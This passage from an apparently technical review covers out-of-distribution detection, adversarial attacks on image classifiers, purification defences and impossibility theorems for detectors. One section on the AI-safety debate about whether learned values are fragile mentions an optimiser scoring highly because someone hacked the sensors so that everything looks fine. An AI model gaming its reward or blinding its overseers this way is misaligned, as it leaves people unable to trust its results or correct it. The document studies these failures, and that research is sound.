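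A classifier has the same problem because its "dog" output only has to separate dogs from the other classes in the training data. An image can exaggerate the distinguishing features without depicting a dog. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published unrecognisable images that image classifiers labelled with high confidence. Maximising a density model's output doesn't solve the problem, because the images it assigns the highest density can be blank or cartoonish.

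Sampling avoids most of these failures because it returns images in proportion to their probability. Suppose one sample in a million exploits an error in the score. Someone who generates 100 images and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 0.01 per cent chance of getting an exploit. With a million images, the chance rises to 63 per cent. A search that follows the gradient of the score can find exploits without relying on the generator to produce them, including some that it would never produce.

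Software testers run searches like this to find images that a classifier gets wrong. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), Dola, Dwyer and Soffa examined three such tools, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, on classifiers of MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers. They used a VAE to decide which of the resulting images were valid, meaning close enough to the training distribution for a failure to matter. On average, 42 per cent of the images were invalid.

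Invalid images also distort neuron coverage, a common measure of how thorough a set of tests is. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. For one small digit classifier, 100 valid images from DeepXplore covered 69.2 per cent of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised coverage to 80.8 per cent. A tester who aims for high coverage may therefore favour images that the classifier will never receive in use.

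Dola and colleagues added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective to search for images that the classifier got wrong but that resembled the training data. They then discarded any that still fell below the VAE's threshold. Starting from the same 200 images per dataset, the new search found more than five times as many valid tests for the digit classifiers as DeepXplore with the same filter. Across both datasets, the average time to find a valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

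But the VAE both guided the search and scored its results, so some of the gain may come from the search finding images that the VAE scores wrongly. The threshold is also rough, because Dola and colleagues set it to separate digits from FashionMNIST clothing, which is much easier than separating good digits from slightly damaged ones.

The rejection rate also depended on the density model. The VAE rejected between 36 and 46 per cent of DLFuzz's images for three of the four digit classifiers and less than 1 per cent for the fourth, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. Both models rejected every image from DeepConcolic. If two density models reject an image, that is some evidence that it is invalid, though density models also share errors, such as assigning higher likelihoods to simpler images.

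### Noticing when a search has left its data

Designers of proteins and materials face the same difficulty. They train a network on measured examples to predict a property, then search for new designs with high predicted values. The search tends to move away from the examples, towards designs whose values the network overestimates.

In *Beyond the training set*, Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023) let the search run and then train a classifier to tell its designs from the training data. The classifier's output gives their out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which estimates the density of the designs divided by the density of the training data.

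Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio is not quite the right quantity, because the predictor's error should depend on how rare a design is in the training data, not on how often the search proposes it. They use the ratio because it is much easier to estimate than the training density, and they argue that the training density accounts for most of the difference in score between two similar designs.

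They tested the method on the protein shell of a virus that gene therapies use to carry genetic material into cells. One network predicted whether a variant would assemble properly around its genetic material, and another predicted how well it would enter cells. Starting from nine sequences, they searched for 15 rounds for variants that maximised the second prediction while keeping the first above a cutoff. They then made and measured about 5,000 designs, including some from every round.

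The search kept only variants that the first network predicted would assemble, but most of those from the later rounds did not. The second network's prediction error, which had been small on held-out examples from the original data, grew sharply from round to round. The classifier's score rose steadily with this error. Disagreement among several separately trained predictors, a common alternative, did not track the error reliably and was worse at separating working variants from failed ones.

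To test whether the score would help a designer, Damani and colleagues discarded designs with high scores and picked the 100 with the highest predictions from the rest. They compared the best measured result among the 100 with the best in the whole experiment. The gap was consistently smaller than when they filtered by disagreement, and with some cutoffs it was zero. It grew again when they loosened the cutoff, because failed designs with high predictions displaced better ones.

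This is good evidence for a detector trained on the output of the search it checks. In this experiment, the search could not exploit the classifier, because the classifier was trained after the search ended. If a designer added the classifier's score to the objective and searched again, the new designs could fall in regions where the classifier had no training data. The designer would then have to retrain the classifier on those designs and repeat the process, much as GAN training alternates between its two networks. The comparison also included only one other score, so a simpler measure, such as the number of mutations, might work just as well.

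### The dispute over generated faces

The difference between sampling and maximising is central to a debate about whether advanced AI systems could learn human values accurately enough to be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that value is fragile, meaning that if one component is left out, such as a dislike of boredom, the future that best satisfies the rest may be worthless.

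Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that a human face is fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks normal. Yet image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Forgetting a component is a mistake people make when they write a list from memory. Grace suggests that a system that learns values from many examples may match those values as closely as generators match real faces.

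Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, object that generated faces show only that a system can sample from an existing distribution. There are no examples of superhuman performance to imitate, so a developer who wants it would probably have to optimise against a learned score. They point out that the image a discriminator rates as most face-like is not a face. In their view, the danger comes from large errors in unusual cases rather than small ones everywhere. For example, the score might be high when someone has hacked the sensors to make everything look fine.

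Some defenders of the analogy answer that no one uses an image generator this way, and that setting a face generator's latent code to all zeros, its most probable value, produces an ordinary face. StyleGAN2 does produce an ordinary face from that code, but the most probable code need not give the most probable image.

A better defence is that a planning system could work like guided diffusion, combining a model of realistic plans with a score for good ones. Critics reply that such guidance achieves safety by keeping outputs typical. They argue that it works for faces because the training data contain many of them, but that it would steer a planner away from good plans unlike any in its data. One critic predicts that a diffusion model trained on images without faces could not produce good faces, however much a face classifier guided it. The low-density sampler gives the defence limited support.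 It produced realistic images that ordinary sampling rarely produces, but it needed a second network to keep them realistic, and they still belonged to familiar classes of object.

Others question whether an intelligent system would search for the maximum at all. People who want a good friendship do not look for whatever would most strongly trigger their idea of a friend. An image designed to trigger a person's face recognition as strongly as possible might look grotesque too. Experiments on images can't settle whether a future system would maximise a score, because they only show what happens when someone does.

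The analogy is also weak on Grace's side of the argument, because realistic samples are evidence that each generated face has the right parts, but not that the generator has learned every kind of face. Someone looking through a page of generated faces would notice a missing nose at once, but could not easily notice that a whole kind of face was missing. StyleGAN-XL produced convincing birds but could not reproduce most of the bird photographs it was given from its training data.

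## Adversarial inputs: detecting them and moving them back to the data

An adversary can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. In *PixelDefend*, Song and colleagues (2017) tested a classifier that labelled 92 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. They ran several standard attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The strongest attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero.

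One hypothesis is that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, where the training distribution has very low density and the classifier has had almost no training examples. If that is right, a system can use a model of the training distribution to reject images that lie far from the data, or to move them back towards the data before classifying them, which is called purification.

### Low density as a warning sign

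Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, without using any information about the classifier or the attacks. The model assigned systematically lower log-likelihoods to adversarial images than to unaltered ones. To detect adversarial images, they ranked each new image's density among those of the training images and treated the lowest-ranked images as suspicious.

Two results in the same paper weaken the explanation. Random changes of the same size also lowered the density, but the classifier still labelled 87 per cent of those images correctly, so low density alone does not make it fail. Changes that raised the density were also much harder for the PixelCNN to detect. Blurring an image usually raises its density, so an adversary who chose smooth changes over grainy ones could plausibly pass this test.

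### Raising the density within a small box

PixelDefend, the purification method that Song and colleagues built on this test, searches a small box around the input for the image with the highest density under the PixelCNN. For CIFAR-10, the box allows each pixel value to move by up to 16. Finding the exact maximum would take too much computation, so the method uses a greedy approximation. It goes through the image row by row and, at each position, picks the value within the box that the PixelCNN rates most probable. If the input value is 120 and the most probable value is 90, the method can only choose a value from 104 to 136. Each choice then affects the predictions for the rest of the image.

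If the adversary moved each value by at most 8, the original image lies inside the box. But many other images do too, and the one with the highest density is likely to be smoother than the original. A larger box makes this worse. Song and colleagues note that if the box is too large, every input turns into the same image, the one with the highest density overall.

Preprocessing images with PixelDefend lowered the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 92 to 85 per cent and raised its accuracy under the strongest attack from 0 to 46 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 70 per cent also depends on adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial images with their correct labels.

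### Taking the generator's nearest image

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaced the density model with a GAN trained on unaltered images. It uses GAN inversion to find the generated image closest to the input, then passes that image to the classifier. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes and keeps the best result. Because the generator has learned to produce only clean images, the closest match should leave out the adversary's changes. The distance between the input and this match can also be used as a detection score, but it detected small changes poorly when the threshold allowed few false alarms.

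On MNIST, one strong attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 99.7 to 14.1 per cent, and Defense-GAN restored it to 98.9 per cent. Beyond a certain number of search steps, accuracy under attack fell because the generated image began to reproduce some of the adversarial noise. The defence therefore relies partly on the generated image not matching the input exactly.

It also requires a generator that can reproduce ordinary images. That is realistic for handwritten digits, but the GANs that Friedman and Weiss inverted could not reproduce most of their own training photographs. When a GAN cannot reproduce an image, the nearest picture it generates may show a different object.

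### Diffusing an image and restoring it

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, needs no search. It first mixes the image *x* with random noise ε,

*x*ₜ = √α *x* + √(1 − α) ε,

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise increases. It then runs an ordinary diffusion sampler from *x*ₜ and passes the result to the classifier. Some OOD detectors use almost the same operation but measure how far the result is from the input.

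An operator can put DiffPure in front of an existing classifier without retraining the classifier, and the method does not assume a particular kind of attack. Adversarial training often fails when the attack differs from the one used in training. In Nie and colleagues' comparison, a classifier trained against small changes in pixel values was 49.0 per cent accurate against such changes, but only 4.8 per cent accurate when the adversary slightly distorted the image's geometry. With DiffPure, accuracy was 70.0 per cent against the pixel changes and 55.0 per cent against the distortions.

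### How much noise to add

Nie and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and adversarial images never increases as the same amount of noise is added to both. They take this to mean that noise washes out the adversary's changes. But the theorem does not give the amount of noise required, which can be large.

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that adversarial CIFAR-10 images were an average Euclidean distance of about 1.08 from the originals, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and each change limited to 8/255. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every value of an image and its adversarial copy, the two sets of noisy images are centred 10.8 standard deviations apart. Someone who had both images could therefore almost always tell which one a noisy copy came from. To bring the centres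 within one standard deviation of each other, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.08, which is more than the whole range from black to white. At moderate noise levels, the defence must therefore depend on how the denoiser and classifier treat what remains of the adversary's changes.

Noise also removes the details that identify the object. Nie and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most the size of the adversary's change plus two terms, which grow with the noise and are zero without it. This is only an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that purification brings an image closer to the original.

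In practice, accuracy under attack first rises with the noise level and then falls. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports this accuracy for DiffPure at three noise levels, measured by how far the noising process runs, where 1 is pure noise.

| Noise level | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
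| 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% |

Raising the setting from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers ordinary accuracy by about one point and raises accuracy under attack by almost eight. Raising it further to 0.4 lowers both. The best setting also depends on the size of the attack, which the operator does not know in advance.

### Accuracy against an adversary who knows the defence

An adaptive evaluation tests a defence against an adversary who knows how it works and optimises against it. Such tests usually rely on gradients, which indicate how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error. If the gradients are missing or misleading, the test misses adversarial images, and the defence looks stronger than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem in seven of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference.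 They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

Gradient-based attacks can fail because the purifier's computation is long. A purifier may run a network hundreds or thousands of times in a row, and a gradient traced back through so many steps can shrink to almost nothing or grow without limit. When Song and colleagues attacked PixelDefend as a whole, they spent about ten hours on 100 images and got back images identical to the originals. This showed only that their search had failed, though they took it as evidence that adversarial images were hard to find. Athalye and colleagues stress that making an attack slower does not make a defence more robust.

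Randomness causes a similar problem. DiffPure draws new noise each time, so a gradient computed for one draw may not be useful for the next. A tester can average over many draws, but must run the whole purifier again for each one. Nie and colleagues saved memory by computing gradients with the adjoint method, which recalculates intermediate steps instead of storing them. *NADD* (2026) notes that this method can overstate accuracy under attack.

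The table compares the original accuracies under attack with later ones. For all the CIFAR-10 figures, the attack can change each pixel value by up to about 8/255.

| Defence | Images | Original accuracy | Re-evaluated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 98.9% | 55% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 70.64% | 46.84% and 45.83% |
| DiffPure, random draws known to the adversary | CIFAR-10 | not tested | 16.8% and 23.7% |

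Athalye and colleagues produced the new figures for PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no more protection than adversarial training alone. The two Defense-GAN figures come from different attacks with different limits, so they give only a rough measure of the drop.

Liu and Wei report the DiffPure figures from three later studies, along with their own result of 23.7 per cent. In the original comparison, the best classifier of the same design that used adversarial training without extra data scored 65.24 per cent, and DiffPure beat it. DiffPure scored well below 65.24 per cent in both re-evaluations.

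Weak tests have remained in use. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* also lists an accuracy of 81.45 per cent for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, from a test that approximates the purifier's gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this test works badly here because the approximation treats the purifier as if it returned its input almost unchanged. That is nearly true of mild blurring or JPEG compression, but a diffusion model changes even clean images considerably.

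A test's result can depend on how much computation the tester uses. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes two tests of a diffusion purifier. One produced no useful gradients and left accuracy at 69 per cent. The other took two days on two A100 GPUs and cut average accuracy to 19.9 per cent.

### Whether randomness counts as protection

Liu and Wei used the same random draws during the attack and the final test. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 71.9 per cent under a basic attack, 59.3 per cent under one that averaged over draws, and 23.7 per cent with fixed draws. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, fixing the draws reduced accuracy from 63.7 to 29.5 per cent. They regard the accuracy that remains with fixed draws as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to misleading gradients. Nie and colleagues had already seen a sign of this in their own experiments, where DiffPure's accuracy fell from 70.64 to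 39.86 per cent when they replaced its random sampler with a deterministic one.

The figures with known draws come from a stronger adversary than most operators would face. An adversary who cannot predict the noise has to find one image that fools the classifier for most draws, and such an image may not exist even when each draw has some image that fools it. Randomness could therefore provide some real protection. Liu and Wei's results do not show how much, because even their attack that averaged over draws found changes that had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best attack on any particular draw.

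Randomness protects much less if the adversary can try repeatedly. If an altered image fools the system on 30 per cent of draws, someone who submits it ten times has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### What diffusion purification changes

Liu and Wei found that purification moves images further from their clean originals, contrary to the usual explanation that it returns images to them. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the original rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 afterwards. A measure of perceived similarity, which is 1 for identical images, also fell from 0.965 to 0.796, so the effect was not just an artefact of measuring distance in pixels.

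Purification made the images as a group more like clean images, according to a standard measure that compares the features of two collections. But across samplers and noise levels, a closer match did not consistently go with higher accuracy under attack. A purified image can resemble the training data in general and still have lost what identified its class.

Liu and Wei offer compression as a better explanation. They fixed the random draws and purified many slightly different versions of the same image, which reduced the versions' distance from their average from about 1.00 to about 0.24. An adversary's change therefore usually has a much smaller effect on the image the classifier receives, although the whole group has moved away from the original. When the draws varied, the purified versions instead ended about 3.28 from their average.

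The amount of compression predicted accuracy well, even across different procedures. In one setting, adding noise and then denoising randomly shrank small changes to 0.201 of their size and gave an accuracy of 35.3 per cent under attack with fixed draws. Denoising without adding noise shrank them to 0.195 and gave 34.9 per cent. When the changes shrank only to 0.552, accuracy was 0.1 per cent.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* supports this account. Its maps of how purifiers respond to small changes show few regions where purification restored the original response and many where it smoothed the changes into one consistent direction.

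According to Liu and Wei, diffusion models compress changes that lead off the data manifold but largely preserve changes along it. This limit is unavoidable because a purifier that removed changes along the manifold would also remove differences between genuine images. An adversary who stays on the manifold therefore avoids most of the protection.

### Errors on the manifold

A classifier can make mistakes on images that lie exactly on the manifold. In the earlier example of black pictures with one white disc, suppose a classifier has to decide whether the disc is left or right of centre but gets a small patch of positions wrong. An adversary can slide the disc into that patch. The resulting image is an ordinary member of the collection, so a density test gives no grounds for rejecting it and a perfect purifier would return it unchanged.

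Athalye and colleagues found such cases for Defense-GAN. Its generator could produce images that looked like a given digit but that the classifier mislabelled. If the defence always found the nearest generated image, it would leave these images unchanged, and Athalye and colleagues conclude that its accuracy would be 0 per cent. The actual defence kept 55 per cent accuracy because its search is imperfect and often returns a different image.

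This result shows that the defence can be broken, but it is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because an imperfect generator can produce images that are not on the true data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele avoided this problem in 2019 by using synthetic images of letters, whose manifold they knew exactly. They found that ordinary adversarial images tend to leave the manifold, but that others exist on it. They argued that the on-manifold images exploit essentially the same errors a classifier makes on unseen test images, so better generalisation should reduce them. The hypothesis therefore describes common attacks fairly well, but it does not hold for every adversarial image.

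An adversary also does not need to start from a real photograph. In 2018, Song, Shu, Kushman and Ermon used a GAN to generate images from scratch that people assigned to the intended class but classifiers did not. The survey *Generative Models for Security* (2021) points out that such images may defeat defences like Defense-GAN because they have no original to restore or added pattern to remove.

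### Generators that join separate classes

The shape of the latent space can also create errors. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, studied data in which each class lies on a separate piece of manifold. A generator that draws its latent codes from a single Gaussian leaves some density in the gaps between these pieces, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found with flows. For example, if one code produces a 1 and another an 8, some codes between them produce shapes that are neither digit.

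Jang and colleagues prove a precise version of this for data with a little noise around each piece, provided that the pieces are far enough apart compared with the noise. The region where the data's density exceeds a suitable threshold has at least one separate part for each class. If the latent distribution is a mixture of fewer Gaussians than the data has pieces, the corresponding region for the generator cannot have the same number of parts. There must then be a point where the generator's density is above the threshold but the true density is below it. A defence that projects inputs onto the generator's output can return such a point as if it were clean.

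Jang and colleagues used a remedy similar to Kamoi and Kobayashi's. They gave a flow one Gaussian per class and trained each Gaussian only on its own class. They tested both versions on three sets of curves in the plane, moving points off the curves by 0.2 and projecting them back. The table gives the average distance between the projected point and the original.

| Curves | Fewer Gaussians than classes | One Gaussian per class |
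|---|---|---|
| Two half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Three spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Two circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

With too few Gaussians, the average error was larger than the change the projection was supposed to undo. Part of the improvement probably comes from better starting points, because the version with one Gaussian per class also started a search on each curve. An ordinary search could start on the wrong curve and get stuck there.

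The experiments do not show how much this matters for photographs. Real classes may touch or overlap, and a bridge between them may contain very little probability. Separating the classes also does not protect against errors within the correct piece of the manifold, such as the patch of disc positions.

### What robust detection would imply

Detectors often miss adversarial images, even though detecting that something is wrong with an image seems easier than classifying it correctly. Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial images were not. Many of the detectors failed even against attacks that were not designed to evade them. Athalye and colleagues found the same weakness in a detector based on local intrinsic dimension, which missed adversarial images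 that the classifier labelled with high confidence.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason for caution. A classifier that can also reject inputs is robust at distance *d* for an image *x* if it labels *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within *d* of *x*. Tramèr proves that such a classifier can be turned into one that never rejects and is robust at distance *d*/2.

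Given an input *y*, the new classifier runs the detector. If the detector accepts *y*, the classifier uses its label. If the detector rejects *y*, the classifier searches all images within *d*/2 of *y* for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

Suppose an adversary has moved *x* by at most *d*/2 to reach *y*. The search must succeed, because *x* is within *d*/2 of *y* and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image, that image is also within *d*/2 of *y*, so it is at most *d*/2 + *d*/2 = *d* from *x*. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within *d* of *x*, so the new classifier's answer is also correct.

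Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips, but it can correct only one.

The construction is useful for checking claims about detectors, though searching all nearby images is far too slow for it to be a practical defence for a real network. Tramèr took 14 published detectors, calculated the classifier accuracy that each one implied at half the distance, and compared it with the best robust classifiers at the time. For 12 of the 14, the implied accuracy was higher than the best known, often by a wide margin. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to have at least 75 per cent accuracy against changes of total size 2.9. This implies a classifier with at least 75 per cent accuracy against changes of size 1.45,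 where the best known classifier had 30 per cent. An MNIST detector was claimed to be robust to changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an adversary could have replaced one digit with another.

Such a claim could still be true if unlimited computation makes robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts this, because adversarially trained classifiers can already reach 100 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images. They make their errors on new images, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power, and the construction uses no extra data. More likely, the detectors' designers tested them against fixed attacks or weak adaptive ones.

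Certified results, which do not depend on the strength of an attack, fit the factor of two closely. One CIFAR-10 classifier had a proved accuracy of 39 per cent for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and a detector had 37 per cent for changes of up to 8/255. With those limits doubled to 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the proved accuracies were 33 and 32 per cent.

The theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the proof uses to add two distances of *d*/2. It therefore does not cover attacks that paste a patch over part of the picture, if the attack is measured by the size of the patch. It also does not limit detectors of naturally occurring OOD images, such as house numbers among photographs, because nobody has searched for images that the detector would accept.

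## Proofs of what no detector can guarantee

Tramèr's reduction limits detectors that face an adversary, but other theorems limit detectors even on ordinary OOD images that were not chosen to fool them. Some of these hold even when the detector uses the exact density of the training distribution, so a better density model would not help. Each theorem depends on assumptions, some of which are much easier to accept than others.

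### Different sources with identical scores

A detector reduces each image to one number, so many different images get the same score. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proved that, for any score computed from a single input, if the training distribution produces different inputs with equal scores, then some other distribution produces scores with exactly the same frequencies. At any threshold, the detector flags the same share of inputs from both distributions, so its AUROC is 0.5.

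The proof constructs the other distribution by drawing an input from the training distribution and replacing it with another input that has the same score, chosen by any fixed rule. The replacements follow a different distribution from the original inputs, but their scores follow the same one. For example, every throw has a log-probability of −log 6 under a fair die's distribution, so a loaded die that always lands on four gets the same scores as a fair one.

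The same thing can happen with an exact density in 3,072 dimensions. If we draw a point from the standard normal distribution and move it onto the line where all entries are equal and positive, keeping its distance from the centre the same, its log-likelihood does not change, because the density depends only on that distance. The entries of the new point nearly always equal a number between about 0.96 and 1.05, so the point is close to the list of 3,072 ones discussed earlier. Displayed as images, the original draws would look like television static and the new points like flat grey squares.

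A typicality test therefore can't separate the two sources, even with batches, because the average log-density of a batch also follows the same distribution under both. Zhang and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional version, along with another source that flips the sign of one coordinate whenever a point falls in either of two opposite quadrants. This empties those quadrants but leaves the log-densities unchanged.

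The theorem establishes that every score misses some source, but not that every score misses the same source. A detector that measured how much the entries vary would catch the grey squares but miss other sources. Combining many scores doesn't solve the problem, because the detector must still accept or reject each image. If it accepts 95 per cent of ID images, it will miss every image from a source that produces only images it accepts.

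The best reply is that some of these blind spots are harmless. The replacement inputs can all be ones the training source could have produced. For CIFAR-10, the undetectable source might repeat a small set of genuine CIFAR-10 photographs. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 would handle them as well as any others, so an operator would have little reason to want an alarm. Images the training source could never produce have a true density of zero, and an exact density model would reject them all.

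Zhang and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a detector should state which out-distributions it is meant to catch. Otherwise it is hard to say that one score is better than another, because each gains power against some out-distributions by losing power against others.

### Densities that depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh also assume a perfect density model, but they question whether density defines outliers at all. They argue that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly detector should give the same answer after any continuous, reversible change to how the inputs are represented. They compare this to classification, where a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when stored in another format, and a perfect classifier could undo the conversion and return the same label. Whether an object is an anomaly likewise should not depend on the format.

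Density tests violate this principle. If a function *f* stretches the space around *x*, the density there falls by the same factor:

*p*_new(*f*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*) / |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|.

Le Lan and Dinh use this formula to show that if a density is positive throughout a convex region, a change of coordinates can make it uniform. For a single number, the change replaces each value with its percentile, the share of the distribution that lies below it. Under a standard normal distribution, 0 becomes 0.5 and 4 becomes 0.99997. The new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so these two points now have the same density. For images, one can replace each pixel value with its percentile given the pixels before it. A density test and a typicality test then both accept everything.

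Another change can give each point *x* any chosen density *s*(*x*), provided *s* stays above some positive minimum. It stretches one coordinate by a factor of *p*(*x*)/*s*(*x*) and leaves the others unchanged. The density at *x* becomes *p*(*x*) divided by this factor, which is *s*(*x*). For a standard normal distribution, setting *s* = 1/*p* reverses the ranking of points by density. The density at 0 rises from 0.40 to 2.5, but the density at 3 rises from 0.0044 to about 226, so a density threshold would now reject values around 0 first.

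Fixing the shape of the final distribution does not prevent this. Suppose points are spread evenly over a disc, and the inner part is rotated by half a turn, with the rotation fading to nothing towards the rim. The points still cover the disc evenly, but those on opposite sides of the inner part have changed places. Le Lan and Dinh convert a distribution to a uniform one, make this kind of swap and convert back, which exchanges the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. A flow whose noise vectors follow a perfect normal distribution could therefore place an outlier near the centre.

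These functions are contrived, but familiar changes of coordinates can also change which points have low density. The 3,072-dimensional normal distribution has its highest density at the centre, but the density there becomes zero if we describe each point by its distance from the centre and a set of angles. A threshold on the density of that distance would reject the centre, much as a typicality test does in the original coordinates.

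Le Lan and Dinh also give an example with pixel colours. They generated 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them close to black. About one in 1,000 was white, and one in 10,000 was a particular dark grey. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the near-black shades are spread over 1,000 times the volume of the white ones, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so a density test flags only the dark grey pixels. The example is weaker evidence against density tests than it seems, because the dark grey pixels are the rarest group. It mainly shows that people also judge anomalies by how much they stand out.

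One can reply that using pixels, or the features of a particular encoder, is a deliberate choice of coordinates. Someone who measures brightness instead of its percentile has decided that equal steps in brightness are equally important. A strict invariance principle would also rule out the distance to the nearest training image, which depends on coordinates but is among the best scores in several of the comparisons above. The principle is therefore too strong to require of every useful detector.

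But this reply implies that the choice of representation is part of the definition of an outlier, so that choice needs a justification. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that it usually has one. Manufacturers tuned film and camera sensors to a standard reference image called the Shirley card, and dataset creators shrank photographs to convenient sizes, but neither did so to make density a good measure of abnormality. Using only meaningful features does not remove the problem, because the same kind of stretching can distort their densities too.

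Zhang and colleagues object that an image outside the support of the training distribution has zero density in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise would make the density positive everywhere. They are right, but very light noise leaves almost no probability far from the original support, so the sources could still be easy to separate. The objection is sound for exact densities, but it is less reassuring in practice because trained models assign positive density to images that the training source presumably could not produce.

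A density ratio avoids the problem without any assumption about supports, since the stretching factor cancels. Suppose *p* is the standard normal density and *q* is the same density centred at 3. At the value 3, *p* is 0.0044 and *q* is 0.40, so the ratio is about 1/90. Replacing each value with its percentile under *p* makes the density *p* equal to 1 everywhere and *q* about 90 at the same point, so the ratio is unchanged. The drawback, as with any likelihood ratio, is that someone has to guess *q*.

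### What ID examples alone can teach

A detector normally learns from a finite sample, so one can also ask whether more examples eventually produce a good detector. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), consider a set of possible pairs, each made up of an ID source and an OOD source. An algorithm receives examples from the ID source only and must choose an accept-or-reject rule from some class of rules. If a share α of future inputs is OOD, the error of a rule is

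(1 − α) × false-alarm rate + α × miss rate.

Detection is learnable if a single algorithm can get as close as desired to the lowest error of any rule in its class, with one sample size that works for every pair of in-distribution and OOD sources in the set. This is hard to achieve because the best rule for a pair may depend on the OOD source, which the algorithm never observes.

Overlap between the sources can make the standard impossible to meet. In the extreme case, both sources spread their inputs evenly over the same interval. If a share α of inputs is OOD, accepting everything gives an error of α and rejecting everything gives 1 − α. The better choice depends on α, but the ID examples contain no information about it, so an algorithm can't use them to choose. Fang and colleagues generalise this by plotting error against α. Any fixed rule gives a straight line, but when the sources overlap,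 the lowest possible error usually follows a curve, so no single rule can achieve it at every α. They prove that no algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs if the set includes every possible pair of ID and OOD sources, unless the class of rules is trivial.

Part of this difficulty comes from not knowing α. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that some overlapping sources become learnable when the algorithm knows α. But *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to the AUROC, which does not depend on α. The earlier example with single numbers shows why. When the ID source is centred at 0, the best ranking for an OOD source at 2 is the worst for one at −2. The ID examples are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can rank well for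 both.

Even disjoint supports don't guarantee that OOD detection is learnable. In ordinary classification, learnability depends on a class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Rules that accept a single interval on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval can accept the outer two of three points and reject the middle one. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that enough labelled examples will produce a good classifier. Fang and colleagues prove that this guarantee doesn't extend to OOD detection, even with disjoint supports, if some rule in the class accepts infinitely many inputs and every input is rejected by at least one rule.

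For rules built from fully connected neural networks, they find that disjoint sources are learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number is enormous. There are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. An algorithm that accepted only images it had already seen would never miss an OOD input when the supports are disjoint, and its false alarms would disappear once it had seen nearly everything that the ID source produces. This algorithm satisfies the definition of learnability, but nobody could collect that many examples.

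Fang and colleagues also have a more encouraging result for a finite list of possible ID distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when each ID distribution on the list has a single rule that comes close to the lowest false-alarm rate and to the lowest miss rate for all of its possible OOD sources. They consider a finite list realistic because researchers work with a finite number of datasets, but a dataset is only a sample from a distribution. Someone with the full list would only need to identify which distribution the examples came from, whereas a developer with CIFAR-10 has to learn the distribution itself.

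### Disjoint supports and the gaps between examples

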